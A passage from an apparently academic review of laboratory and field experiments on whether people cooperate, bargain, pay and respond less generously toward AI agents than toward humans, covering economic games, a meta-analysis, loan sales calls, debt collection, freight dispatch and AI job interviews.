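Two other experiments found no gap, although the researchers in both had predicted one. The first, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), put 236 people into groups of three and added a simple program to each group as a fourth member. Some groups read that the fourth member was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token contributed therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor, so each member earned the most by keeping their own tokens while the others contributed.

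Groups with an "AI" contributed 0.4 tokens less per person than groups with a "human", with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect is smaller than five tokens, a threshold they chose after registering their plan. Five tokens is only 5% of each person's budget, but people typically contributed about 41 tokens. A shortfall of 3.75 tokens would be 9% of that, more than the 6% drop in ultimatum offers to ChatGPT. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats people in the same group as independent although they responded to one another. The experiment therefore rules out a large penalty but not one of the size that Dvorak and colleagues found.

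The experiment's design may explain why the label had no large effect. Members saw only the group's total, not what each member put in. They did not reliably contribute less when the program gave nothing in every round than when it gave everything. If they could not notice a fourth member who never contributed, it isn't surprising that its label made little difference. They also could not single out the AI for worse treatment, since withholding a token from the pot cost the two other humans as much as it cost the AI.

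Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority may also have protected the AI. They point to an experiment by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. The bargaining results count against this explanation, because the gap in that game was nearly twice as large when most of the group appeared human. The human majority could see which player was the AI and make a deal at its expense. The gap therefore seems to depend more on whether people can single out the AI than on how many humans are present. Most sales and service conversations resemble the bargaining game in this respect, because the customer knows who is on the other side.

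The second experiment that found no gap was the dot-estimation study mentioned earlier, *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, by Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues. Participants saw a cloud of dots for 1.5 seconds and said whether it held more or fewer dots than a given number. It always held exactly that number, so neither answer was right. Participants then gave points to an unseen agent, described as a human or an AI, according to whether its answer matched theirs.

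The researchers scored each person's allocations from −12 to 12. Zero means treating agreement and disagreement alike, and a positive score means giving more to an agent that agreed. Scores averaged between about 1 and 3.5, depending on the kind of choice, and differed by only about 0.05 between human and AI agents. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The result shows that people punish an AI for disagreeing about as much as they punish a human. It doesn't show that they treat the two equally well, because the score doesn't directly compare what humans and AIs receive overall.

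Two other features of the experiment made a penalty unlikely. Participants never awarded points to themselves, so they gave up nothing by being generous to the AI. They also didn't know what it would do with money, because Zhuang and colleagues kept this vague to make the two versions alike. Whether people met a human or an AI depended on the day they took part, with 50 to 100 people a day, which guards against differences between the groups less well than assigning each person at random.

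Each participant in the dot experiment also dealt with only one kind of partner, so those who met an AI had no human to favour over it. This seems to matter in bargaining, where the difference in offers was larger for players who faced one opponent of each kind. It can't be the whole explanation, since offers still differed by half a point between players who saw only humans and players who saw only AIs. A shopper who can choose between a "chat with a person" button and a "chat with our AI" button might therefore show more bias than one who finds only a bot.

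Nationality may matter too. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Japan played the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma once, against either a human or an AI. They cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while 604 Americans in an earlier experiment had cooperated less with AI agents than with humans. The time between the experiments could explain some of the difference. Still, the bargaining study used only Americans, so its 18% figure may not apply in Japan.

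### The average across earlier experiments

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which people dealt one to one with a human or with an artificial agent that performed equally well. It averaged each of 23 kinds of response separately rather than calculating a single average penalty, because generosity, trust and liking are different things. The table gives the six that matter most here. A value of −0.5 means people scored half a standard deviation lower with an agent than with a human. The last column gives the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than sampling error.

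| Response | Average difference | 95% interval | Studies | Real variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 0% |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 | 32% |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| Rating of the partner's competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 | 78% |
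| Rating of the partner's likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 | 88% |

The penalty is largest when people give something away and expect nothing in return, as in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to share a sum. A difference of 0.65 standard deviations means that a typical person facing a human is more generous than about 74% of people facing an agent. The average penalty is close to zero when the outcome also depends on what the partner does. This makes sense if people care less about a machine's welfare but still want a good result for themselves. For example, a buyer who needs a deal has reason not to insult the seller, whether the seller is a human or an agent.

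Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, only where they had ten or more studies. The averages for helping and for moral engagement each rest on fewer, so they were not checked and may be too high. The studies of trusting behaviour disagree a good deal. Some found less trust in agents and some found more, so their near-zero average describes few of them well.

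Dvorak and colleagues found a drop in trust of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which lies outside the interval in the table. The kind of machine may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none that qualified used generative AI. Most of the agents were robots, scripted characters or programs that a hidden person controlled. People may have trusted a simple scripted agent because they could predict what it would do, and been less sure about ChatGPT. Or participants may have exaggerated the contrast because they chose for a human and for ChatGPT side by side.

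Some studies in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues changed more than the label, because the human and the agent could also differ in looks and voice. Agents scored lower on likeability and competence when they looked different from the human partner, but not reliably lower when the two looked alike. Some of what seems to be a reaction to the word "AI" may therefore be a reaction to the agent's appearance. The likeability gap was also larger in games and service encounters than in lessons or ordinary conversation. But when people faced an opponent, they reported more satisfaction with an agent than with a human. Someone who dreads haggling with a salesman might prefer to deal with a machine, even while offering it less.

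### Doubted labels, small stakes and missing AIs

Most of these experiments required deception. Godazgar and colleagues told people that some players were AIs when none were, Mutzner and colleagues presented a program as a person in half their groups, and Zhuang and colleagues invented the other agent. Godazgar and colleagues told everyone the truth afterwards, but participants who learn that one label was false may distrust the next. Zhuang and colleagues recruited only people who had said they were comfortable with deception experiments, which may have made some of them suspicious.

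When asked at the end, 9.2% of the bargaining players said they had doubted that the opponents labelled as AI really were AI. In the common-pot experiment, 18.6% had doubted the make-up of their group. In the dot experiment, 32 of the 500 participants suspected that there was no other participant or questioned the story about giving money to an AI. A player who thinks an "AI" is really a person will presumably treat it as one, so doubt should make the measured penalty too small. If the doubting bargainers ignored the label, the gap among the rest would be about £0.17 per round instead of £0.154. Doubt could also hide a small effect in an experiment that found none. When Mutzner and colleagues left out the doubters, the estimated advantage of the human label rose from 1.1 tokens to 3.1, but a difference of that size could still easily be due to chance. The study of ChatGPT did not rely on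 this kind of deception and still found a penalty.

Participants also dropped out, and Godazgar and colleagues could analyse 2,234 of the 3,249 people who joined a bargaining group. They don't report whether people with one label left more often than people with the other. If players who appeared as AI quit in frustration at poor offers, the gap measured among the remaining players would be smaller than the true gap.

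Experiments that change only the label can't show why people respond to it. A player might make an AI a low offer because they don't care what it earns or because they expect software to accept anything above zero. Godazgar and colleagues leave both explanations open, and Dvorak and colleagues suggest a general lack of trust only as a preliminary explanation.

Holding behaviour constant also removes whatever a real AI would do differently from a human. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* notes that cooperation depends on how a partner behaves as well as on what people think it is. In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT offered more than people did and accepted lower offers. The researchers calculated that its involvement raised average payoffs in several of the games despite the hostile reception. People may therefore penalise an agent for being an AI even when dealing with it leaves both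 sides better off than dealing with a human would. An agent could also leave both sides worse off if it bargains so rigidly that people have good reason to avoid it.

The sums at stake were tiny. A bargaining player could win at most £3.06, and in the common-pot experiment the 100 tokens each person received per round were worth less than seven pence, so acting on a dislike of AI cost people little. A supplier negotiating a year's contract with a purchasing bot has more reason to set her feelings aside, but also more reason to worry about what the bot might do, so higher stakes could either shrink the penalty or enlarge it.

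## Experiments that separate dislike from expectations

To find out why people treat an AI worse than a person, researchers have, besides changing labels, asked people what they expect of the AI, changed who receives its share, or let people judge its work before paying for it.

### What people give up to avoid an AI

The most direct way to measure Becker's discrimination coefficient is to make avoidance cost money. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) did this in *For What It's Worth*, using an ultimatum game with 480 participants. Responders could choose whether the split would be proposed by a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI deciding alone on a person's behalf. Most chose a human, and responders demanded more money to settle with the AI.

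Erlei and colleagues tested whether responders avoided the AI because they expected worse offers from it. They asked participants to predict how their opponents would behave and rewarded accurate predictions. Most responders who expected to earn more from the human chose the human, which fits self-interest and dislike of the AI equally well. But responders who expected to earn more from the AI also overwhelmingly avoided it, so by their own estimate they were giving up money.

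Such a choice puts a minimum on a responder's coefficient. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she expects to earn $3.00 from a human and $3.60 from the AI. She picks the AI only if

$3.60 − d ≥ $3.00,

so if she picks the human, her d is more than $0.60. It could be much more, since she might have turned down $5.00 as well. An experimenter could find the exact figure by adding a bonus for choosing the AI and raising it until she switched. If she switched at a bonus of $0.50, her coefficient would be $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. The extra money that responders demanded from the AI gives another estimate. A responder who would accept $2.50 from a human but wants $3.00 from the AI seems to value avoiding it at $0.50, although part of that may be a wish to punish a stingy proposer.

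This is the best laboratory evidence for dislike in Becker's sense. Indifference to a machine's earnings can't easily explain it, because the AI was bargaining for a person, but uncertainty might. A responder who has always bargained with people and never with software may be much less sure of her $3.60 than of her $3.00, and many people will give up some expected income for a safer bet. That part of the coefficient reflects unfamiliarity rather than dislike, and it may disappear when people can choose their partners repeatedly. Erlei and colleagues also published their results several months before ChatGPT's release, when few people had ever talked to a capable AI.

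### When nobody receives the AI's share

If people offer an AI less because nobody receives its share, they should offer more when a person could receive it. Fu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, 26 in each of three treatments. One group bargained with each other, and another bargained with the language model GPT-5.4, whose points nobody received. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against someone else instead of their own earnings. Points that went to the AI could therefore become another participant's pay.

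Each pair had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, the second player made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both received nothing. Each refusal multiplied the first player's eventual payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. Participants played ten rounds with changing roles and opponents, and were paid 40 yen a point for one round chosen at random.

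Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would agree at once on 84 points for the first player and 16 for the second. The calculation runs backwards from the last stage:

- In the third stage the first player could keep all 100 points, which two delays would reduce to 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
- In the second stage the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. The remaining 40 would be worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the second player.
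- In the first stage an offer of 16 is therefore enough.

Participants' opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human, 38.3 to an AI whose points might go to a person, and 38.2 to an AI whose points would go to nobody. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to humans, 11 of 130 to the AI with a beneficiary, and 9 of 130 to the AI without one.

A possible human beneficiary therefore barely changed what people offered the AI, which counts against indifference as the reason for the low offers. The test was weak, however. To avoid steering participants, the researchers told them only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, and left them to infer that other people's payments might too. Most understood the rule, but many said it had little effect on their decisions. Another reason Fu and colleagues suggest for the low offers is that the first player's strong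 position made it tempting to ask for a lot. Human first players took 62.4% of the pair's total payoff against the AI without a beneficiary and 57.5% against other humans.

The beneficiary seemed to matter more to responders. They accepted 85.3% of offers below 50 points from humans and 86.0% from the AI whose points were worthless, but 97.6% when a person might receive the AI's points. The first two rates give no sign of dislike, since people who hated dealing with an AI should have refused its offers more often. The rise to 97.6% fits concern for the person who would lose out if the offer were refused. Lower stakes don't explain the rise, because participants in the third treatment had only an even chance of receiving their own earnings. Refusing an offer therefore cost them less on average than in the second treatment, which should have led to more refusals.

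Still, the rise comes from a drop in refusals from 18 to 3. Each treatment had 26 people, who responded about five times each, so a few stubborn participants could account for much of the difference. Refusing also could not earn a responder more. The AI almost always opened with an offer of 40 points, and even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to her in the next stage. The 18 refusals of an AI without a beneficiary hurt only the responders themselves. Some responders may have been angry, and others may not yet have understood the game, since such refusals nearly disappeared in the later rounds.

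In those later rounds, responders accepted low offers from the AI more readily than those from humans, and reported less anger and disappointment after bargaining with it. A low offer from a person can be an insult, but people may not take one from software personally. The same lack of feeling that leads people to offer an AI less may therefore also make them more willing to accept its offers.

*Ultimatum Bargaining*, published in 2024 by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, also tested the effect of a beneficiary, this time in the ordinary ultimatum game. Participants generally treated algorithms and humans alike, but gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. This is stronger evidence of concern than the Osaka responders' behaviour, because it cost the participants money. The researchers also varied whether they described the algorithm as imitating people, described it as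 trying to maximise its gains, or gave no explanation. Someone who discriminates because of expectations should treat an imitator of people differently from a maximiser, but participants generally did not.

### What people think an AI may do

People may have nothing against an AI and still apply different rules of fairness to it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, start from a formula in which breaking a social norm has a psychological cost. For someone dividing money, it can take this form:

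satisfaction = money kept − k × (norm − amount given)²

In this model, a person minds giving less than the norm but doesn't mind giving more, and k measures how much she minds. If she has £10 to divide and the norm is £5, her best choice is to give 5 − 1/(2k) pounds, which is £4 when k is 0.5. Suppose she gives an AI only £3. She may mind breaking the norm half as much when the recipient is an AI (k = 0.25), or she may mind just as much but think the norm for an AI is £4. Researchers who record only her choice can't tell which explanation is right.

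Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms directly, though for splits that an AI makes rather than receives. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how socially appropriate it was to give away each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half read that a person had made the split, and the other half read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings show what they thought other people approve of, which may differ from their own feelings.

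Participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model. But they rated the model's split lower than the person's in eight of the eleven cases, covering every gift from nothing to £7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.21 for a gift of £4 and 0.20 for the equal split, about a third of the distance between adjacent answers. Low expectations of the model can't explain this, because participants knew exactly how much it gave. Dislike of greed can't explain the gap for an equal split. People seem to disapprove somewhat of letting a model make the decision at all.

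Their disapproval doesn't extend to everything a model does. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou think this is because an overgenerous model is unfair to the person it acts for. Participants also found it about as acceptable for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it.

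People who disliked AI in general would approve when someone rejects an AI's low offer and object when an AI rejects someone else's. The ratings look more like rules for an employee, under which a model may defend its principal's interests but should not dictate terms to others or give away the principal's money. If so, people would be more accepting of an AI negotiating for a supplier when it turns down a bad price than when it imposes one.

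People's ratings may not match their choices, though. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and others in which people rejected low offers more often from an AI than from humans, but rejected generous offers from an AI less often. Niszczota and Antoniou's own experiments also leave out how much a person ought to offer an AI, which is the norm that matters most for the Osaka proposers.

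### Expecting a smarter opponent

People can treat an AI differently because they think well of it. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a game called the beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' choices. The player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share it.

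A player who expects the others to choose at random expects them to average about 50, so a guess of about 33 looks sensible. If the others all guess 33, about 22 is better, and if they all guess 22, about 15 is better. Players who keep reasoning this way, and expect the others to do the same, end up at zero. A player's choice therefore depends partly on how far she expects her opponents to reason. The game is a good test of expectations because choosing a number is not a way of being unkind to them.

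The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Three students chose zero against humans, compared with 11 against the models. Asked why, 6 of the 11 mentioned the models' ability to reason. Another 4 expected the models to cooperate by picking the same number, so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. This is statistical discrimination without hostility, since the students expected the models to reason or cooperate better than people.

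Practice may account for part of the difference, because every student played against humans first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player contest against humans was the students' first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages falls from 6 points to 4.1, which could be due to chance. Students still chose zero about three times as often against the models, though that result is also borderline.

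The students' high opinion of the models was wrong, since both models chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt their results, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. A student who picked zero brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Both models are now very old, and a current one would be much more likely to follow the reasoning to zero.

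Expecting an AI to be rational can lead people to bargain harder with it. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, so someone who expects an AI to play this way will offer it less without disliking it. The Osaka proposers may have reasoned like this, and participants who faced the AI were slightly more likely to say that they had probed for the lowest offer it would take. That expectation would have been wrong, because GPT-5.4 refused almost a fifth of offers below 50 points and, when it moved first, nearly always offered 40 points, although 16 would be enough between two selfish players.

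Fu and colleagues asked participants for predictions before the game. Those about to face an AI predicted much the same opening offers as those about to face a human, and taking predictions into account did not remove the differences between treatments. But participants predicted what people would offer, not what the AI would accept, so this does not settle whether the low offers came from indifference or from strategy.

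### Paying for games that an AI designed

If people dislike AI itself, they might also pay less for what it makes. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in a small market with 1,025 Americans in three studies. Some participants improved very simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI that wrote the code. In other cases, an AI came up with the instructions itself. Buyers tried a game and then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A spinner then picked a price at random, and a buyer whose limit was above it paid that price and got the game. Buyers did best to state their true limit, because overstating or understating it could only hurt them.

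The AI's games were better. Among buyers in the first study they were worth 47 cents on average, compared with 37 cents for games that people had designed. What matters for discrimination is whether the AI lost part of this advantage once buyers knew who had designed what. Across the studies, buyers who did not know paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who did know paid 6.0 cents more. Because buyers had already tried the games, they had little reason to rely on beliefs about AI in general. The difference between the two premiums is therefore close to a pure measure of taste, and it puts the average discrimination coefficient at

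6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8 cents.

A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79), but the estimate is not very precise. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 cents, so the results are compatible with a penalty of nearly 7 cents, which would be substantial for a 37-cent game. They are equally compatible with a preference for AI-made games of about 5 cents.

Two findings support the result. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled correctly who had designed 92.8% of the games. Buyers who saw no labels could not tell the games apart, and put the chance that a person had designed a game at about 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's. However, an AI also wrote the code for the "human" games, so buyers who object to any use of AI could not choose a game made without it. Handmade furniture or live music might bring out a preference that these games did not.

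Buyers also showed no special concern for the human designers. Some read that a designer would receive whatever they said they would pay, and others read that their answer would not affect the designer's pay. The AI's advantage was about the same in both groups, although buyers in the first group could have rewarded a designer at very little cost to themselves. If the spinner made every price equally likely, a buyer who raised her limit by 10 cents gave the designer 10 cents and had a one-in-ten chance of overpaying by about 5 cents, an expected cost of half a cent. Few buyers may have noticed this, however.

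The designers' expectations, however, changed when they got good evidence, as the statistical model predicts for a false belief. Before seeing what the AI could do, amateurs predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals from creative industries predicted 17 cents less. Once they had read the AI's idea, but before they had played the game, they expected it to beat theirs. Some of the original error was presumably vanity about their own work.

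A buyer who doesn't mind that an AI designed her game may still mind negotiating with one. She can play the game before deciding what it is worth to her, but a customer who answers a sales call has to decide within seconds whether to stay on the line, based on little more than her opinion of AI callers in general. Low expectations can therefore hurt an AI negotiator or caller much more than they hurt an AI-made product.

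A buyer's relationship with a game's designer also differs from her relationship with an AI she negotiates with. The designer wants nothing more from her while she plays, but the AI is negotiating for a better deal at her expense. She may wonder whether it is using what she tells it. She may also want to be heard or to appeal to the other side's sympathy, as a borrower might when explaining a missed payment, whereas a player has no reason to do this with a computer game. The results from the market for games suggest only that a dislike of AI, if people have one, does not automatically extend to everything AI produces.

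### Weighing dislike, indifference and expectations

Dislike in Becker's sense is the best explanation of why people avoid an AI when they have a choice, but it explains less well how they behave once they are dealing with one. The Osaka responders refused low offers from the AI no more often than low offers from humans, and the American raters thought refusing the AI was no more excusable. If dislike lowered the value of any dealing with a machine by a fixed amount, it should have shown up in these results too.

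Indifference fits the bargaining results better, though not all of them. In Godazgar and colleagues' three-player game, the penalty hardly shrank when players believed that the AI was bargaining for a person. The Osaka proposers didn't respond to a beneficiary either, but the responders apparently did. Perhaps people hesitate to wipe out a stranger's earnings, which refusing an offer can do, but don't mind reducing them somewhat by offering three points less. If so, reminding people that an agent works for a real person would do more to prevent refusals than to raise offers.

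People clearly expect different things from AI than from humans, and they can expect too much of the models, as the students did, or too little, as the game designers did. The experiments don't establish how much of the AI penalty in bargaining comes from such beliefs. To separate them from indifference, the same people would have to divide money with a human and with an AI, both when the other side can refuse the offer and when it can't. Someone who gives the AI less even when it can't refuse cares less about it or about whoever it acts for, while someone who gives it less only when it can refuse expects it to accept a lower offer.

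None of these experiments separates dislike from unfamiliarity either. Erlei and colleagues compared how much responders expected to earn, but not how sure they were. A cleaner test would have the human and the AI each make an offer, then show the responder both before they chose. A responder who took $3.00 from the human over $3.60 from the AI could not be worried about what the AI might do.

It is also unclear whether people object to the AI or to the person who sent it. The British raters may have marked down an equal split because a model made it, or because the person it acted for had not bothered to make it themselves. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study did not reliably punish partners for choosing to delegate, but those partners were strangers playing for small sums. A borrower whose bank has replaced its staff with a machine has more reason to blame the bank.

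## Field experiments with customers and workers

Participants in laboratory games usually risk a few pounds, but a borrower who ignores a debt collector can damage his credit record, and an applicant who is curt with an interviewer can miss out on a job. Several firms have run experiments on how customers and job applicants respond to AI. In two experiments, the same chatbot made calls with and without disclosing that it was an AI, so the difference in results measures the penalty for being known to be an AI. The other experiments compared an AI with human staff, so their results also reflect differences in skill and convenience.

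### Selling loans by phone

In the 2019 sales calls, proficient workers, inexperienced workers or a chatbot offered loan renewals to clients of a financial services company. The chatbot told some customers at the start that it was a chatbot, told others later and never told the rest, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, an announcement from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

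When it disclosed nothing, the chatbot sold four times as much as the inexperienced workers. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by at least 79.7%, so a disclosed chatbot sold at most

4 × (1 − 0.797) = 0.81

times as much as an inexperienced worker. The disclosure alone took the same software from the level of the company's good sellers to slightly below that of its beginners.

The researchers found the same drop after allowing for customers who hung up or never answered. Disclosure did less damage when it came late or when the customer had already used AI. Both findings fit the idea that customers underestimated the chatbot. A customer who learns late has already heard it do the job, and one who has used AI may have better-informed expectations. But late disclosure also gives people less time to act on a dislike, and someone who has more or less agreed to a loan may find it awkward to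 back out. Customers with experience of AI may also have liked it more to begin with.

Choi and colleagues point out that the callers made an attractive offer and needed only one response, which came within a minute. Saying no took no effort, so slight reluctance could have been enough to lose a sale. The calls also took place several years before most people had spoken to a capable AI, so the 80% figure is poor evidence of how customers would treat a current voice agent.

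### Offering loads to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. The platform randomly assigned the drivers to different versions of a chatbot dispatcher, which called to ask whether they could take a particular load. One version began by saying it was an AI. Others added humanlike interjections, fillers such as "um", or both, and one combined humanlike speech with disclosure. The calls date from 2022 or earlier.

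Disclosing that the agent was an AI reduced the share of drivers who responded by 11.1 percentage points, from about 85%, according to Xu, Dai and Yan's *Online Appendix*. Humanlike speech raised the share by 5.6 to 7.3 points. It also seems to have weakened the effect of disclosure, since disclosure reduced responses to the most humanlike version by only 5.5 points.

The platform needs drivers who will carry loads, and disclosure did not measurably reduce their number. About 35% of drivers who got the plain, undisclosed call showed an intention to accept. With disclosure the figure was 0.8 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 points lower to 4.0 points higher. If the drivers who stopped responding had been as interested as the rest, it should have fallen by about

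11.1 × 35 / 85 = 4.6 points,

which lies outside that interval. The likeliest explanation is that most of the drivers who were put off by the disclosure would have turned down the load anyway. The platform lost some conversations but apparently few willing drivers.

The contrast with the sales calls is even greater than the figures of 11 points and 80% suggest, because the loan company lost actual purchases. One reason may be that a driver with an empty truck wants work, and the call might bring him some. Another may be that he did not have to rely on the chatbot for anything important. In the sample calls, drivers asked what the load paid, and the chatbot replied that somebody would discuss the price later. A driver who said yes had agreed only to hear from a human dispatcher, whereas the loan customers had to decide about money during the call.

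Some drivers may also have recognised the plain chatbot as a machine without being told. Disclosure gave them no new information, so the experiment can't measure how they would have treated a person. If there were many of them, the true penalty was larger than 11 points.

### Collecting overdue debts

The lender that Choi and colleagues studied randomly assigned about half of 147,424 overdue loans to AI callers. The AI called these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human collectors took over on the sixth. Humans handled the other loans throughout. The AI's sample scripts don't disclose that the caller is an AI, but its synthetic voice made this clear.

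The table shows how much of the overdue sum the lender had recovered by each day, discounted for delay.

| Days after the due date | AI first, then humans | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The lender also left very small debts with the AI permanently. Choi and colleagues compared loans just under the 300-yuan cutoff (about $42) with loans just over it, which went to humans by the sixth day. The AI was 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. For borrowers with good credit scores, the long-run gap was only about 2 points. These borrowers may have needed little more than a reminder, which a machine can give as well as a person.

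Promises to pay were a large part of the human callers' advantage. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by an AI promised to pay, compared with 65% of those called by a human. Among those who promised, 34% of the AI's borrowers and 54% of the humans' borrowers paid by the end of the day, even though a promise to a human could be for the following day and a promise to the AI had to be for the same day.

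Some of the AI's "promises" were errors, however. When a research assistant read 100 transcripts that the software had marked as promises, only 84 contained one. If the other 16% of borrowers paid at the 21.7% rate of people who had promised the AI nothing, the rate among genuine promisers was

(34.4 − 0.16 × 21.7) / 0.84 = 36.8%.

That still leaves a gap of about 17 points, but human collectors had other advantages. They could keep a case for an extra day if they obtained a promise, and they lost 300 yuan of salary for each false promise they recorded, so they had good reason to press for promises that borrowers meant. They also followed up sooner, typically waiting about an hour and a half before calling again on the same day, compared with more than three and a half hours for the AI. People probably do feel less bound by a promise to a machine, but not all of the 17-point gap is evidence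 of that.

### Separating the debt collector's skill from the penalty

None of the borrowers dealt with the same software while believing its voice was human, so the experiment can't measure the AI penalty directly. But it offers some evidence about how much of the shortfall has other causes.

Human collectors called each borrower 6.1 times on the first day of calls, compared with 4.8 times for the AI, and left less time between calls. Choi and colleagues used differences among the human collectors to estimate that the AI's longer intervals explain about 1.7 of the 8.8 points by which it fell behind that day, leaving about 7 points due to other factors.

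The AI's poor understanding of speech explains some of the rest. During 2021 the lender replaced its AI in stages with versions that recognised and understood speech better. Between the first and fourth versions, the amount collected in the first five days rose by 3 points, a quarter of the average five-day gap. Borrowers were still dealing with a machine, so this gain came from improved skill. Long silences still ended 22% of the AI's calls, and some replies that fitted none of its categories also ended calls. A human collector would have handled many of these calls better, regardless of how borrowers felt about machines.

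Borrowers who started with a human collector in the first few months of the job repaid only 1.1 points less on the first day than those who started with a senior one. This small gap means ordinary selling skill can't matter very much, so the AI's larger shortfall must come from something else. It could be the AI penalty, or it could be that the software, unlike any new employee, couldn't follow a conversation. Both plausibly contributed, but the experiment can't show how much each did.

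Choi and colleagues suspect that the AI also did lasting harm. Borrowers who began with the AI had repaid 0.7 percentage points less after a year, despite months of human calls to anyone who still owed money. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. By contrast, borrowers soon caught up if their first call came from a junior collector or at a weekend, when calls are less effective.

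This comparison is weaker than it looks. After a year, borrowers who started with a junior collector had repaid 0.2 points less than the others, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points, so junior collectors could have done as much damage as the AI without the study detecting it. There is also another possible explanation for the missed payments. The lender kept borrowers in the same group when they fell behind again, so those who had started with the AI would usually hear from it first the next time. They may have paid late because they had learned that the early calls were easy to ignore, rather than because they resented the lender.

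### Interviewing job applicants

The strongest field evidence against a general bias comes from the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomised 67,056 applications. About 60% went to an AI voice agent, 20% went to a human interviewer, and in the remaining 20% the applicant chose between the two. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI, and also told them that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

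Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. Among applicants who believed that AI would affect them badly at work, 65% still picked it. Of the company's recruiters who answered a survey, 61% had predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews.

The 78% does not show that applicants preferred talking to an AI, because the AI was also more convenient. They could speak to it when it suited them, including immediately after the invitation, while a human interview usually meant waiting. The way the company asked may also have raised the figure. If remote applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment office, where a human recruiter asked the question. The 69% is more convincing,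 although these applicants were also choosing between a phone call and a face-to-face interview.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also more likely to start work and to stay for a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a newer version of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the productivity of those hired did not decline. The AI probably gave recruiters more information, because its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, while the humans' covered 5.5.

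Bias against the AI may have reduced this gain. In 5% of the AI's interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine, and technical faults spoiled another 7%. If those who refused were as employable as everyone else and got no second chance, their refusals reduced the number of offers by about 5%. The AI's interviews still produced 12% more offers, so its other advantages more than made up for the strong aversion of a few applicants.

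Applicants who stayed on the line with the AI were about as willing to recommend the company as those interviewed by a human (8.97 versus 8.84 on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance). They found the AI less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% after a human interview). Only about one in seven of the people who received the survey completed it, so these answers may be too favorable to both kinds of interviewer.

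Weaker applicants were more likely to choose the AI. Applicants who chose it averaged 3.14 out of 6 on a language test, against 3.37 for those who chose a human. Perhaps strong candidates expected to impress a person, or weak ones hoped for an easier interview. Either way, a firm that offers the choice should not judge its AI by comparing applicants who pick it with those who don't.

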